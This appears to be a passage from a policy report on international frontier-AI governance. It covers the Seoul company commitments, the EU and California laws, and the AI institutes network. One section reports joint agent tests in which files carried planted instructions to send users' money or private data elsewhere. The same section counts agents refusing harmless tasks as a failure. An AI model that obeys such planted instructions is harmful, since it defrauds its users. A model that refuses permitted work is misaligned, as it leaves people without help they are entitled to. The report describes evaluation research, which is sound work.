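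That last promise goes well beyond answering a questionnaire, because keeping it might mean abandoning a product worth billions of dollars. But each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. According to a note in the text, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text names no assessor and sets no penalty. A company may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

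Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time, but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Which promises the companies kept

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

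By December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on personal devices.

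Nine of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight described conditions under which the company would halt development. Under the Seoul text, companies can define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the commitments. Still, fewer than half of the signatories had clearly published the kind of limit that made the commitments worthwhile.

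The published frameworks are also vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition, and companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development.

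Nuclear power had decades to develop its practices, so low scores were unsurprising. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly.

Some companies have since withdrawn part of what they promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the seven experts who graded the companies were independent of it. One called the changes a "moving goalpost". Z.ai and Mistral still had no full framework.

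The Seoul text allows for changes, but its promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition. A company that might exceed its own threshold because a rival has done so is no longer making that promise.

Its reason may be sincere. A developer that stops alone loses customers, and the world may be no safer if a less careful rival carries on. This is an argument for binding rules, which would remove the disadvantage by applying to every developer. Anthropic and OpenAI moved some way towards this position in 2026, when both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if companies in several countries, including China, did so together on terms that others could verify. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it had been triggered, and neither offered to go first. Still,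 both have said publicly that they could accept a common rule, whereas the tobacco companies offered their code to keep governments from imposing one.

### How company policies became law in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. METR quotes one criterion, which requires signatories to define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie above the model's present level. This requirement is similar to the Seoul promise but leaves companies much less room to use vague words like "severe".

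California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that also covers models it uses only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size.

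The California law does more about detection. It protects employees who tell the authorities that their company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's response.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, while four of the five were weakening their pledges to pause. This incentive may have contributed to the weaker pledges, but competition could explain them just as well. The EU's approach has less of this problem because its code prescribes more of what a framework must contain.

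California's law came two years after Anthropic's first policy. Governments took nine years to turn the voluntary consent procedure for hazardous chemicals into a treaty, although passing a state law requires persuading fewer people than agreeing on a treaty does.

The Seoul commitments did not cause the EU to regulate AI, since EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the commitments were announced. But the companies' policies did supply details that lawmakers would otherwise have had to invent. They included thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards before the EU's code of practice or SB 53 existed. The chemicals procedure helped treaty negotiators in much the same way.

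But neither law is a treaty. A developer that does no business in Europe or California is outside both, and a legislature can repeal its own law without consulting other countries. The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes systemic risk when a company has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, while California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times higher. Treaty negotiators could start from these two definitions, but they would still have to choose between them.

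### Whether anyone has used the codes to resist a law

Tobacco companies promoted their marketing standards as a reason not to pass stricter rules. OpenAI made a milder request in August 2025, while California was considering SB 53. It wrote to the governor asking California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

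OpenAI proposed replacing state rules with other commitments, some of them weaker. The EU's code is tied to a binding law, so accepting it in place of state rules would mostly have saved companies from doing the same work twice. But an agreement with a federal agency can be voluntary, and a company would have escaped a legal duty by signing one. OpenAI did not argue that the Seoul commitments made law unnecessary.

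The companies had no common position either. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 the following month. The Future of Life Institute judged that the public reassurances about safety from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their stance on legislation. That is evidence of inconsistency, and perhaps of insincerity, but it does not show that the companies offered voluntary codes as an alternative to legislation.

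The US government has come closer to presenting voluntary measures as the better option. It says its work in the network of AI institutes is partly meant to help industry develop voluntary standards.

### Ten institutes and three joint tests

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are technical bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Their mission statement describes the network as a "forum" for sharing research, testing models together, agreeing on how to interpret the results and helping other countries take part (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It gives the network no authority over any developer.

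The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a trial that autumn, giving the same tests to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school maths problems the Americans measured 96.4 per cent accuracy and the Singaporeans 89.9. After comparing their code, the teams found they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the answers differently. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2 per cent.

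Scores on a reading test differed even more. The British institute got 73.3, Singapore's got 77.5, and the American institute, which had put extra effort into the instructions it gave the model, got 82.7. If a treaty restricted models that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the institutes' scores differed in the same way, the American institute would report a violation while the other two would clear the same model.

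The network ran two more exercises in 2025, and every member except the United States took part in both. The first, in February, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it. The other tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, gives the results.

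Part of the agent exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to somebody else. The better of the two models passed about 57 per cent of tasks in its best language, and the other about 35 per cent. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99 per cent.

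The agents were a little less dangerous than those figures suggest. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, and a safety treaty would have to measure them separately.

The institutes also used two other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. Their judgements differed from those of human judges in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. An inspectorate would therefore still need many skilled people. In a separate set of hacking tests, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. More capable models would probably have worked around these faults, but an inspector who overlooked the faults could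 underestimate what a model can do.

The participants said they were studying methods, and they did not name the models in the agent tests. Anyone checking treaty compliance would have to name the model and reach a verdict.

### The network without "safety"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

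The new name describes the joint tests better than the old one did, but the focus of the tests did not change. In the 2024 trial, the institutes were already exploring questions of method "rather than" trying to produce "novel or safety-oriented results".

But the founding statement had given them a wider purpose. They were to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions to address those risks". One of the network's three original priorities was assessing the risks of advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Since the change of name, members have published a list of agreed principles for evaluations (February 2026) and a guidance document (July 2026). Both explain how to run and report a test, but do not address what a government should do with a model that turns out to be dangerous.

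UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members had not agreed on whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. This is a clearer sign of the narrower purpose, because a safety organisation would need such a theory to decide what to test, whereas an organisation devoted to measurement can leave the question open. The members still do some work on dangerous capabilities. In July Canada's institute discussed which details of tests on weapons of mass destruction evaluators should keep private.

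The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States involved. The American institute took part in neither exercise in 2025, but it later hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed its own draft guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the institute takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

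### How the three arrangements score

| | Hiroshima code and reports | Seoul commitments | Institute network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Empty mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veto | By custom | No | No written rule |
| Excuse | No clear case | No clear case | No clear case |
| Missed review | None scheduled | None scheduled | None scheduled |
| Falling demand | No, but too early | No, but too early | No, but too early |
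| Treaty parts, out of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

The G7's motives are hard to classify because it included governments that preferred voluntary rules as well as the EU, which was then writing a binding law. The motives of the companies at Seoul are also hard to classify. The network of AI institutes is rated "no" on the sponsor criterion because the American government, which launched it, had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention two months earlier.

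The Hiroshima scheme gets credit for one treaty part because OECD staff run it. The Seoul commitments also get credit for one, because companies have used thresholds and safety frameworks and two legislatures have found them usable. They get no credit for comparable data, since each company sets its own thresholds. The network has its members' permanent staff, and its joint tests deserve partial credit.

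These scores are slightly better than those of the AI summits, and the arrangements look more like unfinished first steps than decoys. The Seoul commitments have the best claim to being a first step, because part of their content is now law. But this evidence comes from domestic law, which needs only a majority in a legislature. The Hiroshima scheme would be the easiest to misuse, because a company can join without changing its practices and then point to its listing.

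### What a treaty would still need

A treaty on frontier AI would need the kind of work the network does. Governments could not enforce a common limit if their inspectors got scores nine points apart on the same model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July 2026 guidance on how to make evaluations comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

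Measuring a model also requires access to it. The 2024 trial used a model that anyone could download, and the later exercises relied heavily on public test questions. Treaty inspectors would have to examine unreleased models, probably during training, and know if a company had given them a weaker version. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still depend "entirely" on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. That is slightly too strong, because Britain's institute also tests advanced models, though it depends on the companies' cooperation to do so.

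The network has no authority to act on a result either. In a paper for the July meeting, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask what decision a test would inform and which results would change it. The network's members have not answered those questions for governments. They have not agreed on a score at which a developer would have to stop, and they have no procedure for a government that disputes another's finding.

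China's absence from the network is the hardest gap to fill, because the American wish to use the network to "counter authoritarian influence" makes an invitation unlikely. Yet China has people who could do the work. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own experts, and its founding dean, Yi Zeng, was one of the seven people who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. Chinese companies have also made safety commitments at home that mirror the ones from Seoul, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that METR lists.

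Chinese scientists could check whether their tests agree with everyone else's without joining the network. They could run the same test on the same downloadable model and exchange logs, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024. School maths would be a sensible first subject, since neither side would want to share its test questions about weapons.
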